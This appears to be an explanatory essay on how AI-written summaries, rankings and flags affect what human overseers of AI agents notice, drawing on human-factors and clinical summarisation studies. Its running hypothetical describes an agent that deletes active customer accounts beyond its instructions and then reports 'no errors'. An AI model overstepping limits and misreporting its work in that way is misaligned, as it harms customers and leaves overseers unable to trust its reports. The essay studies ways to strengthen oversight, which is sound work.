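# How AI summaries, rankings and flags shape what human overseers understand

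## What does an AI system put between an overseer and the situation?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as people deliberately monitoring what a system does and intervening when its behaviour, or the setting in which it is used, creates a risk that calls for action. Some laws now require this oversight, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems.

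An overseer, the person charged with that monitoring, often sees the process only through another piece of software. A radiologist works through a list of scans that an algorithm has sorted. A security analyst sees alerts from a network, and someone in charge of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) may see one paragraph per task. Each display is based on a source record, which is the full chart, log or case file. Most of the terms for what happens between the record and the overseer come from research on people who supervise automated systems, which began decades ago in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

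### A thousand runs a day

In a hypothetical company, an overseer is responsible for 1,000 AI agent runs a day, in which agents issue refunds, clean up databases and update customer accounts. Ten of the day's runs contain a serious problem, but nobody knows in advance which ten. Every run leaves a full record of the agent's steps, and she has time to read 80 of them. In one of the ten bad runs, an agent told to delete inactive accounts also deleted several that customers were still using, and then reported success.

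Suppose first that she gets a short summary of every run. She can skim the whole day, and the paragraph for the bad run reads "Removed 212 inactive accounts, no errors." The summariser has selected what to include before she opens anything. The customers' accounts are an omitted detail, something in the source record that the summary leaves out, and nothing in the paragraph shows that they are missing.

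A ranked list instead shows all 1,000 runs in order of estimated seriousness, and she reads from the top until her time runs out at number 80. If the score depends heavily on error messages, the deletion run, which produced none, might be at number 600, so she would not reach it.

Flags single out certain runs for her attention. If 45 runs are flagged, she can read them all and still have time for 35 others of her choosing. If 300 are flagged, she has to choose among them with no help. The number of flags depends on a threshold that somebody chose, perhaps months ago and with a different mix of tasks in mind. Flagging also loses a distinction that a ranking keeps, because a run that scored just below the threshold looks the same to her as one that scored zero.

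The summary covers every run but leaves out detail from each, while the ranking and the flags keep the records complete but draw the overseer's attention away from most of them. A product can combine these effects. If it shows summaries only of flagged runs, for example, the overseer misses the unflagged runs and some of the detail in the flagged ones.

### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for an overseer's knowledge of what is going on. Mica Endsley set out the standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) builds on it. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

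In the deletion run, perception would mean noticing that some of the deleted accounts had logins from last week. Comprehension would mean realising that these were active customers' accounts and that the agent had therefore gone beyond its instructions. Projection would mean expecting customers to complain by the evening and the agent to repeat its mistake in tomorrow's batch. The summary in the example prevents perception, and therefore the other two, because it leaves out the logins. But she can also perceive a fact without comprehending what it means. She might read "212 accounts" and fail to connect it with the fact that the company had only about 190 inactive ones.

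*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still lack an agreed operational definition of situation awareness, and that some regard the term as a label for a mix of mental activities. Others object that Endsley's three levels misdescribe a continuous loop in which expectations guide what a person looks for and new information revises those expectations. Still others attribute awareness to the whole arrangement of people, tools and interfaces. That view has some appeal where no individual could hold 1,000 runs in mind, but it is of little use for finding out whether this overseer would have noticed the deleted accounts, a narrower question that Endsley's levels are suited to.

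Whether awareness in this sense improves performance is a separate question. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count alone doesn't show how many other studies looked for the link and did not find it.

### Two ways to measure it

The method with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, ask factual questions about all three levels, and score the answers against what was actually happening. An overseer of agents might be asked how many runs are changing customer data right now, which of them has exceeded its instructions, and which will need undoing within the hour.

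In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people helped a swarm of 20 simulated robots find a target while marking hazardous areas on a tablet. The screen went blank twice during each five-minute task, and each time the participant answered 14 questions, some by marking cells on a grid. Participants were instructed to choose "I don't know" rather than guess.

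The same participants also filled in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which asks people to rate their own awareness after the task. It consists of ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (D): how unstable, complex and variable it was. Four concern the attention the person could supply (S): arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. The remaining three concern understanding (U): the quantity of information, its quality, and familiarity with the situation. The score is

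SART = U − (D − S)

An example with made-up ratings shows the weakness. An overseer who reads smooth summaries might rate each understanding item 6, each demand item 2 and each supply item 5, for a score of 18 − (6 − 20) = 32. On another day she works from raw logs, finds the work hard, and rates each understanding item 4, each demand item 6 and each supply item 4, for a score of 12 − (18 − 16) = 10. Her score is more than three times as high with the summaries, but none of the ten items tests whether she knows about the deleted accounts, which she could well have found on the day she used the raw logs.

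In the reviews that Moens and colleagues gathered, most studies comparing SART with factual questioning found no significant correlation between them. The explanation they report is that self-ratings also reflect a person's confidence and workload. People who have just succeeded also tend to rate their awareness higher, whatever they knew at the time. And people can't lower their rating for a fact they don't know they are missing, such as a detail omitted from a summary. In the swarm study, participants with higher SAGAT scores tended to finish with their robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 with distance, on the second attempt), while SART scores showed no significant relation to performance.

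SAGAT has limits of its own. Moens and colleagues report that it detected an expected difference in awareness between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. Those are good figures, but they depend on the researchers' expectations having been right. Writing good questions requires a detailed analysis of the task, and the questions do not transfer easily to other tasks. Pausing work to ask them is also hard in a working hospital ward, and reviews disagree about whether the interruptions disturb the performance under study. Even so, asking users of an AI summary only whether they felt better informed measures something closer to confidence than to awareness.

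### Which part of the work the aid takes over

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguish four stages that a machine can take over in whole or in part: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. For the 1,000 runs, gathering means collecting the logs and pointing the overseer to some of them. Analysis means working out what an agent did and how serious it was. Choosing would be a recommendation to restore the deleted accounts, and acting would be restoring them.

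The three aids belong to the first two stages, gathering and analysis. Flags and rankings determine which records reach her, so they do part of the gathering, although the score behind them is itself analysis. A summary is mostly analysis, since it condenses hundreds of steps into a statement of what happened, but it also filters by leaving steps out. She is still formally responsible for choosing what to do and acting on it.

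That division is less protective than it looks. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and here she now makes decisions about records the aid has put in front of her. A run she never opens stands, so a low rank is in practice a decision to let the run stand, although the system has no authority to decide anything.

### A wrong answer and a missing one

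Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older formulation in which the automated output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable. Over-reliance, the broadest of these terms, means accepting a wrong AI output when checking it or using one's own judgement would have led to a better result.

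The first two can occur without causing harm. An overseer who approves a summary without thinking may be showing automation bias even if the summary is correct. Over-reliance requires both an error and an available alternative that would have been better. If the full record of the deletion run would have misled her just as the summary did, trusting the summary was no worse than reading the record. Sterz and colleagues note the opposite failing, in which people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs.

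An aid that gives a wrong answer creates a different problem for the overseer from one that gives no answer. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested this difference at the first failure after the automation had worked properly for a long time. They treat incorrect advice as the trigger for automation bias, and missing advice as the test of complacency. If the summary states "no errors", the overseer can doubt that statement and compare it with the log, but if the deletion run merely lacks a flag, she has no claim to check. She would have to search the unflagged runs for a reason to examine one more closely.

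An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single model for both and found that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits an overseer with other duties. It also suggests being careful about blaming her when she misses something. An overseer who has time to read 80 records but stops after the 45 that were flagged could fairly be called complacent, but one who reads 80 and misses a serious problem because the deletion run was not among them has monitored as much as she could.

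### What effective oversight needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they set out four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably. She needs causal power, which means she can take an action that would make a real difference. She needs epistemic access, which means she knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it, though her knowledge need not be perfect. She needs self-control, which is the ability to decide on that action and carry it through, and she can lose it if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Finally, her intentions have to fit the role.

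All four can fail in the 1,000-run case. A stop button gives her no causal power over a run that finished at three in the morning, so she needs a way to restore the accounts. Productivity targets can undermine her intentions if they reward accepting AI outputs quickly, a danger Gaube and colleagues raise. They warn more generally that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

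The aids most directly affect epistemic access. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring depends on whether the relevant cues are available to the overseer, whether she detects them, and whether she interprets them correctly. A ranking can make cues far easier to detect in the runs near the top. A summary can make cues less available. If it omits a login date, she won't find the date however carefully she reads, unless she opens the record behind the summary. To take over when a system fails, which Gaube and colleagues count as the least demanding form of effective oversight, she must also understand the situation well enough at that moment. People who have only been monitoring tend to struggle with this, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

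Without the aids, she could read 80 records at random, but on an average day she would find fewer than one of the ten bad runs. Thirteen overseers at her pace could read everything, but the staff would have to grow in step with the number of runs. Asking one person to go faster has drawbacks too. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had participants operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, though 30% of participants showed no correlation between the two on either measure of workload. Some people might therefore cope with a heavier load, but that would be a poor basis for staffing. Gaube and colleagues list prioritisation among the supports for detection, as a way to manage overload. They add that real-time human oversight may not be feasible for systems of many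 interacting agents.

The National Academies describe a fallback for operations that run too fast or produce too much data for manual control. People stop expecting to catch each error before it happens and work in an outer loop, where they can switch the automation off or change how it behaves. The overseer of the 1,000 runs would then decide whether to suspend the account-deleting agent or rewrite its instructions. To decide, she needs to know how often such deletions go wrong across the whole day's work, and the 80 worst-looking records are a poor sample for estimating that.

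## What do AI summaries leave out or change?

If a program writes a summary from a log and from nothing else, the summary cannot carry more information about the run than the log does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let Y be what actually happened, X the source record and t(X) a summary of it. Then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, adds the condition that no other source of information comes in. A language model does bring something else, namely general knowledge, and its summary of a chart might point out that two of the patient's drugs interact when nobody had written that down. But this is knowledge about drugs. The model has no second view of the patient, so a symptom that appears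 in the summary without any basis in the chart is a guess.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information by what a decision maker can achieve with them. By this standard, a log is at least as informative as a summary if an overseer with the log can match any result she could get from the summary, whatever the decision and the losses involved. This is always true when the summary is made from the log alone, because she could write the same summary herself and act on it. Statisticians call such a summary a garbling of the log. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the term with worked examples.

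The converse of the theorem also holds. Unless the summary preserves all the information in the log about what happened, the log would serve the overseer better for at least one decision. For example, a summary that is adequate for billing may be useless for deciding whether to restore a customer's account. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the theorem to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

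All of this assumes that reading costs nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that kind of assumption by making information depend on what the observer is able to work out. They take a set V of prediction methods open to the observer, find the smallest average error that any method in V can reach with the evidence and without it, and define usable information as the difference:

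I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Their example is an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, yet an ordinary reader gets almost nothing from it. Decrypting it raises the usable information but not the mutual information. A log of several thousand lines is similar for a person with two minutes to read it. If V contains only the conclusions she could reach in that time, a good summary may well give her more usable information than the log. The log could give more to a colleague with a free afternoon.

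### When is it worth opening the record?

Suppose that 90% of agent runs are routine, 8% have a minor fault and 2% have a serious one. The summary of a routine run reads "completed", and the summary of any faulty run reads "completed with issues". Intervening prevents the harm but incurs a loss of 5. Missing a serious fault incurs a loss of 20, and missing a minor one incurs no loss.

The summaries of one run in ten include the words "with issues", and a fifth of those runs have serious issues. Intervening on one of these runs gives the overseer a loss of 5, while leaving it alone gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. So she should leave it alone, and her average loss over all runs is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40. She would lose as much without summaries, because her best policy would still be to do nothing.

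The summary nonetheless scores well on a general measure of information. It removes 0.47 of the 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the state of a run, or about 87%. The remaining 13% is uncertainty about whether a fault is minor or serious, which is the only thing she needs to know. She should intervene once the probability of a serious fault passes 5/20, or 25%, but this summary never raises her estimate above 20%. QuantEcon gives a related example in which two signals have equal mutual information, but people who would switch actions at different probabilities rank them in opposite orders. A summary can therefore score high on informativeness without helping with a particular decision.

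If she opens the record of every run marked "with issues" and intervenes only on the serious ones, her loss falls to 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 per run, plus the effort of reading one record for every ten runs. Before counting that effort, she saves 0.30 per run, so reading is worthwhile if the effort per record is below 3, in the same units as the loss. Without the summaries, she would have to read every record to get the same result, which would be worthwhile only if the effort per record were below 0.30. The summaries are therefore no use to an overseer who reads nothing else, but they make reading a record worthwhile at up to ten times the effort.

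The calculation assumes that no run with a serious fault is labelled simply "completed". If one in five of them is, as happened with the deletion run whose summary read "no errors", she still loses 0.16 per run even if she opens every marked record, not counting the effort of reading. Half of that loss comes from runs labelled "completed", which she has no reason to open.

### Summaries of summaries

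Overseers of large operations often read a digest of reports that a person or program has already condensed. An agent might report on its run, a second model might summarise each team's reports for the day, and a third might condense the team summaries into one page. If each step independently keeps a given detail with probability 0.8, the detail has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of reaching the page. After five steps, the chance falls to 33%. For a detail to have an 80% chance of surviving three steps, each step would have to keep it about 93% of the time. By the data-processing inequality, a later step cannot restore what an earlier one dropped unless it goes back to the log.

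Independence is a strong assumption. If all three steps use the same model, or the same idea of what is relevant, a detail that gets through the first will probably get through the others, and close to 80% of details could survive on average. But the same kind of detail would go missing every time, and someone who had read a hundred of these pages might never have seen an example of it.

Human organisations had this problem before computers wrote reports. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from evidence and then passing on the inferences instead of the evidence. For example, an inspector who thinks a building is probably safe, but could not get into the basement, reports that it is safe. Her manager has no good way to judge the inference and has to trust her, and people further up the organisation treat it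 as a fact. March and Simon saw that this gives considerable influence to whoever is closest to the evidence. An AI summariser now often has that role, so a fair test compares its summaries with the ones people would have written, as well as with the record.

### Clinical summaries against the chart

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written records of the senior physician's first ward round with the physicians' originals for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote their records from each patient's earlier notes. Three experienced emergency physicians, who did not know where each record came from, checked all the records against those notes.

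| Errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The models left out more than twice as much as the physicians did but did not invent more. One physician, for example, recorded blood pressure drugs that the patient never received. The models' typical omissions also seem more serious. Both models left out changes in vital signs and positive findings from abdominal examinations, whereas the example given for the physicians is leaving minor imaging findings out of the diagnosis.

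The same graders nevertheless gave DeepSeek's records the highest overall score, 24.14 out of 25 against 23.86 for the physicians, largely because of its lists of alternative diagnoses and its assessments of prognosis. Expert readers who had the source notes to hand therefore rated the records with the most omissions as the best. This does not mean that they preferred a worse summary, because the lists and assessments go beyond summarising.

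The findings on harm are harder to use because the significance tests do not match the reported figures. Zhu and colleagues report significantly more high-harm records from the models than from physicians (eight from DeepSeek, five from GPT-5.1 and two from physicians, p = 0.02), but those counts give a p-value of about 0.16. They also report no significant difference in average harm, although their means and standard deviations imply a clear difference, with the physicians' records the safest.

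An older study found that a more advanced model wrote fewer summaries with inaccurate or unsupported content, but left out relevant information almost as often. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had two models from 2023 summarise the same 100 emergency visits. The share of summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 10% with GPT-4, and the share with a hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the note, fell from 64% to 42%. The share with a relevant omission only fell from 50% to 47%. These omission figures slightly understate GPT-4's improvement, because its summaries were more than a third shorter but included about as much of the relevant material. Still, the reviewing physician judged that two of GPT-4's omissions could cause permanent harm. One was the hospital's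 emergency stroke alert, and the other was a measurement of the pressure inside a patient's eye.

The error rates in the two studies are not comparable because the tasks and graders differ, but the pattern is similar. A plausible reason is that invented findings give developers a clear target because they are wrong by any standard, while an omission is wrong only relative to someone's view of what matters. A summary that cuts 800 words to 235 has to leave most of the text out. Stronger models than GPT-5.1 are now in use and may well judge relevance better, but a lower fabrication rate would not be evidence that they do.

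In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a summarising tool on recent patient records before their hospital system deployed it. Of the comments they left on 147 summaries, 71 were positive, 46 were about missing information, 20 were about confusing information and only five were about hallucinations or errors. One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although a note the tool had processed listed them. Another, according to the physician's comment, described a narrowing of the aortic valve as moderate when the cardiology note called it severe. (The paper's discussion words this swap ambiguously and could be read as saying the reverse.) A reader would have had to open the note to notice the change, because the summary would read fluently with either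 word.

These counts include only what readers chose to mention, and a reader who does not open the notes cannot report what is missing from the summary, so 46 is probably too low. Part of the problem was a technical limit that is now out of date. The tool ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could take in only 8,192 tokens (units of text, mostly short words or parts of words), and one physician complained that it had room for only two notes. GPT-5.1 can take in 400,000. But a larger limit does not help with details that the tool read and left out. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the prompt caused some of those omissions, because the tool used the same fixed instructions for emergency physicians and primary care physicians, who look for different things in a chart.

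### Conclusions that outgrow their evidence

A summary can keep its source's main finding but change how broadly it applies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole category without saying how many members it applied to, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them.

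Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the researchers asked for a summary of each, the number with a broad conclusion rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the number further for DeepSeek (87), ChatGPT-4o (80) and LLaMA (93), and lowered it only for Claude (24). Nobody has established why. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced the problem.

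To compare the models with humans, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 medical articles that specialists had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Specialists writing for other specialists are a demanding standard, and a university press office might have written broader summaries than they did.

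The counting rule is strict enough to include some harmless changes. If an abstract reports that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats and the summary has "does not", the change counts, though it would mislead few readers. So the rates overstate how often a summary would lead someone to a bad decision. Most of the newer models in this study did worse than the older ones, but the last tests were in March 2025, and the trend may not have continued. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests one possible cause. Models rated unquantified scientific claims higher than laypeople and experts did, which might lead them to write such claims where a person would have been more careful.

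The same thing could easily happen when an AI summarizes a log. Suppose the agent in the deletion run had looked up five of the 212 accounts and found all five inactive. A summary could naturally shorten that to "Checked that the accounts were inactive", which would leave out the overseer's best reason for opening the record, that the other 207 accounts were not checked.

### What a narrow request leaves out

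Some omissions come from the request rather than from the model's inability to pick out what matters. People who are busy with one task can miss something obvious, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that the experimenters had pasted into it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on what language models report.

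The main experiment used 64 short radiology descriptions. Each included a lung nodule and a life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and presses on the heart. Four models received every description with each of three instructions: report all clinically significant findings (open), give a detailed work-up of the nodule (focused), or report the nodule and nothing else (strict). The inattentional gap is the drop in how often a model reports the dangerous finding when the instruction changes from open to a narrower one. Shin counts only the cases in which the model reported the finding under the open instruction, which rules out the explanation that the model was unable to recognise it.

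With the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. With the strict instruction, none of them reported it. The models completed the nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so a test of the assigned task alone would have found few problems. The effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

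The objection that the models were only doing as they were told seems right for the strict instruction, where a score of zero is not surprising. But the focused instruction doesn't forbid anything, and a radiologist who received it from a colleague would surely mention a collapsing lung. Shin replies that instructions cause the human effect as well, and cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out melanoma. Blame matters less to an overseer than the fact that she often didn't write the instruction and, like the physicians with the fixed prompt, may not know how narrow it was.

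Newer models did not all do better. Shin ran 24 of the radiology cases on three flagship models. GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when the prompt forbade any mention of other findings and warned that a mention would count as a failure. Shin attributes the difference to how disposed each model family is to report safety problems, and hypothesizes that this comes from differences in training, which the companies could test. But Opus 4.8 was also the most recent of the three models, so its later release could explain part of the difference. The samples were also small, and GPT-5 returned so many empty answers that only nine cases remained for the focused comparison. Shin assembled the cases from templates and used language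 models to score the answers, so a test on real scans with radiologists as judges would be stronger evidence.

The length of an answer seems to affect what it leaves out. When Shin asked one narrow question about the nodule, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never included the dangerous finding. When Shin asked three questions, the answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from never reporting the finding to reporting it in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never reported it. A tight word limit on summaries might therefore cause more omissions with some models than with others.

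The remedy that worked was a second model. Shin gave it GPT-4o-mini's narrow report and the original description, with an open instruction to name any critical finding that the report had left out. It recovered the finding in all 24 cases. In 24 other cases with no dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts. If that rate of one in eight held for agent logs, a second model checking 1,000 runs a day would raise roughly 120 false alerts, more than the overseer has time to read.

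## What do people believe and remember after reading an AI summary?

An omission or mistake in a summary affects oversight only by affecting what the reader believes. Counting errors doesn't measure this effect, because a reader may spot an error, ignore it or never need the detail it concerns. In some experiments, people who read AI summaries ended up with false memories, different preferences or shallower knowledge. In others, they answered questions about as well as people without the summaries, or better.

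### A false detail about something the reader saw

Information that people receive after an event can change how they remember it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno adapted a 1978 experiment to test whether an AI summary can cause this effect. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a car turns at a junction with a stop sign or a yield sign and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT, which was accurate for half of them and named the wrong sign for the other half. Participants then had to answer from their memory of the video, not from the summary, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*.

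Of the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those with the accurate summary identified the sign correctly, against 44.8% of those with the misleading one. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* concludes that more than half the sample had acquired a false memory, which is too strong. About 55% of the misled group answered wrongly, but so did 16% of those with the accurate summary. The difference of 39 percentage points is still a large effect for one changed detail. The readers were not skimming. Each sentence appeared on its own page, and they had to wait at least a second before moving on, according to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*.

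It is less clear that the summary overwrote a memory. Someone who never noticed the sign had no memory of it to overwrite, and would probably answer with whichever sign the summary mentioned. Both versions of the summary mentioned a sign, so comparing them can't show how many people had missed it. Adding a third group, whose summary left the sign out, could show this. TecnoAndroid cites as evidence of overwriting that participants were right 96.6% of the time about details missing from the summary, such as the time of the accident. But those details may just have been easier to remember than a road sign.

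This distinction matters less for oversight than for a theory of memory, because in both cases the reader's answer came from the text she might have been asked to check. Some US police departments already use AI to draft reports from body camera recordings, and their guidelines usually require a human to review the draft. TecnoAndroid mentions a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Any reviewer would catch that error, but a wrong road sign is plausible, and an officer who checks the draft from memory a day later may well remember the sign the draft describes. Checking the draft against the recording would avoid this problem.

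Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not significantly help. In the misled group, 46.3% answered correctly if they believed the text came from an AI and 43.4% if they believed it came from a human transcriber. Participants' trust in AI and their experience with chatbots made no difference either. One likely reason is that general suspicion doesn't help a reader work out which of the text's 21 sentences to doubt.

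The researchers also audited 20 ChatGPT and Gemini summaries of the videos. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of them left out the collision. The misleading text in the memory experiment contained a wrong detail instead of a missing one, so the experiment does not show how such omissions affect readers. People who had watched the car hit the pedestrian would presumably remember it even if the summary left it out, but someone overseeing 1,000 agent runs has no such memory of most of them.

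In Endsley's terms, the question about the sign measured perception. Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يؤثر على ذاكرة الإنسان* reports that participants also had to say who was at fault, which would require comprehension, but the 83.6% and 44.8% figures cover only the question about the sign.

Earlier experiments found similar effects with chatbots. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime, then asked them questions, five of which were misleading. Фокус's *Світ Орвелла став ближче* reports that people questioned by an AI chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as people who got the misleading questions in writing. In a later experiment by the same group, people who received misleading AI summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information and felt less sure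 of what they did remember. If that result holds more widely, one false sentence could weaken a reader's memory of the accurate ones around it.

### Changes of tone

A summary can also change the impression its source gives. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, tested whether this affects decisions by having 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The abstract describes people as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely in relative terms.

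The experiment measured how far readers follow a summary that has already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that AI summaries generally make people want to buy things. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers chose examples in which the tone had shifted dramatically, for instance from negative to positive. A person who reads praise and wants the product is responding sensibly to the text. The models were also small or old. The only commercial one was GPT-3.5-turbo, and three of the five open models were small enough to run on a laptop.

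Such dramatic shifts were rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used a language model to classify 1,000 reviews of electronics and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. Three of the four summarising models changed the category in about 15% of cases, most often from positive to neutral. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries, 7.9% were more positive than the review and 8.1% were more negative, while only 1.4% turned a negative review into a positive one. In a random sample of these summaries, the average effect on people's willingness to buy might therefore be close to zero.

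Some of the shifts were not clearly mistakes, either. One reviewer liked a tablet's apps and appearance but disliked its storage and battery, and was returning it. The classifier rated the review neutral but rated GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The return arguably makes the review negative, in which case the summary reflected the reviewer's opinion better than the classifier's neutral rating did.

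Even if a summary tool's errors in tone averaged out to near zero, that would be little comfort to an overseer, because describing a harmless run too harshly does not make up for describing a dangerous one too kindly. The errors may not average out in practice, either. *Soft Deception by Design* studied hotel summaries already in use and found them more positive than the reviews by 0.23 points on average, and by up to 0.45 for low-quality hotels. Some of that pattern could arise because an excellent hotel leaves little room for exaggeration. Still, if summaries of agent runs followed the same pattern, they would be most inflated for the worst runs.

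Willingness to buy depends partly on comprehension of the reviews, but also on taste and budget. It is not one of the levels of awareness, and it does not show which faults the reader knew about.

A much larger experiment, with real purchases, suggests that tone has a smaller effect when people have a lot to lose. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers on a car sales platform in Asia to see no summary of the reviews, a balanced one, or one that listed only strengths. When the summary had no label, removing the weaknesses raised the rate of dealer appointments from 2.51% to 2.70%. The purchase rate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, which was not a significant change, but with only 70 and 85 purchases the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, and buyers normally spoke to a dealer before paying,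 so they had a reason and an opportunity to look beyond the summary.

In this experiment, labeling the balanced summary as AI-generated raised appointments to 2.97% and lowered purchases to 0.05%. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers assumed an AI had gone through a great many reviews, which made the strengths more convincing at first and the weaknesses more worrying when it was time to pay. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, an AI label meant as a warning can instead make a summary more credible.

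### Can people learn less from the same facts?

In the experiments on memory and tone, the harm came from summaries that misrepresented their sources. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun argue in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) that even an accurate summary can leave people with shallower knowledge. They reason that someone using a search engine has to find sources and combine them, while someone reading an AI answer skips that work.

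A PNAS Nexus article describes seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In a typical one, people used either a chatbot or ordinary Google search for as long as they liked to learn about a subject such as growing a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Tech.co's *Yet Another Study Shows That AI Use Makes You Less Knowledgeable* reports that the chatbot users felt they had learned less, put less effort into the advice, and wrote shorter and more generic texts with fewer facts. The difference remained in an experiment where both groups saw the same facts. In another, 1,501 readers who did not know which tool the writers had used rated the chatbot users' advice as less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

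The advice is an indirect measure of knowledge. People who know a lot may write only two lines if they don't care about the task, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out as a limitation that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. An overseer who is accountable for missed problems might try harder. Of the three levels, the task comes closest to comprehension, because useful advice requires connecting facts and deciding which of them matter to somebody else. But nobody compared the writers' understanding with a set of correct answers, as a SAGAT test would.

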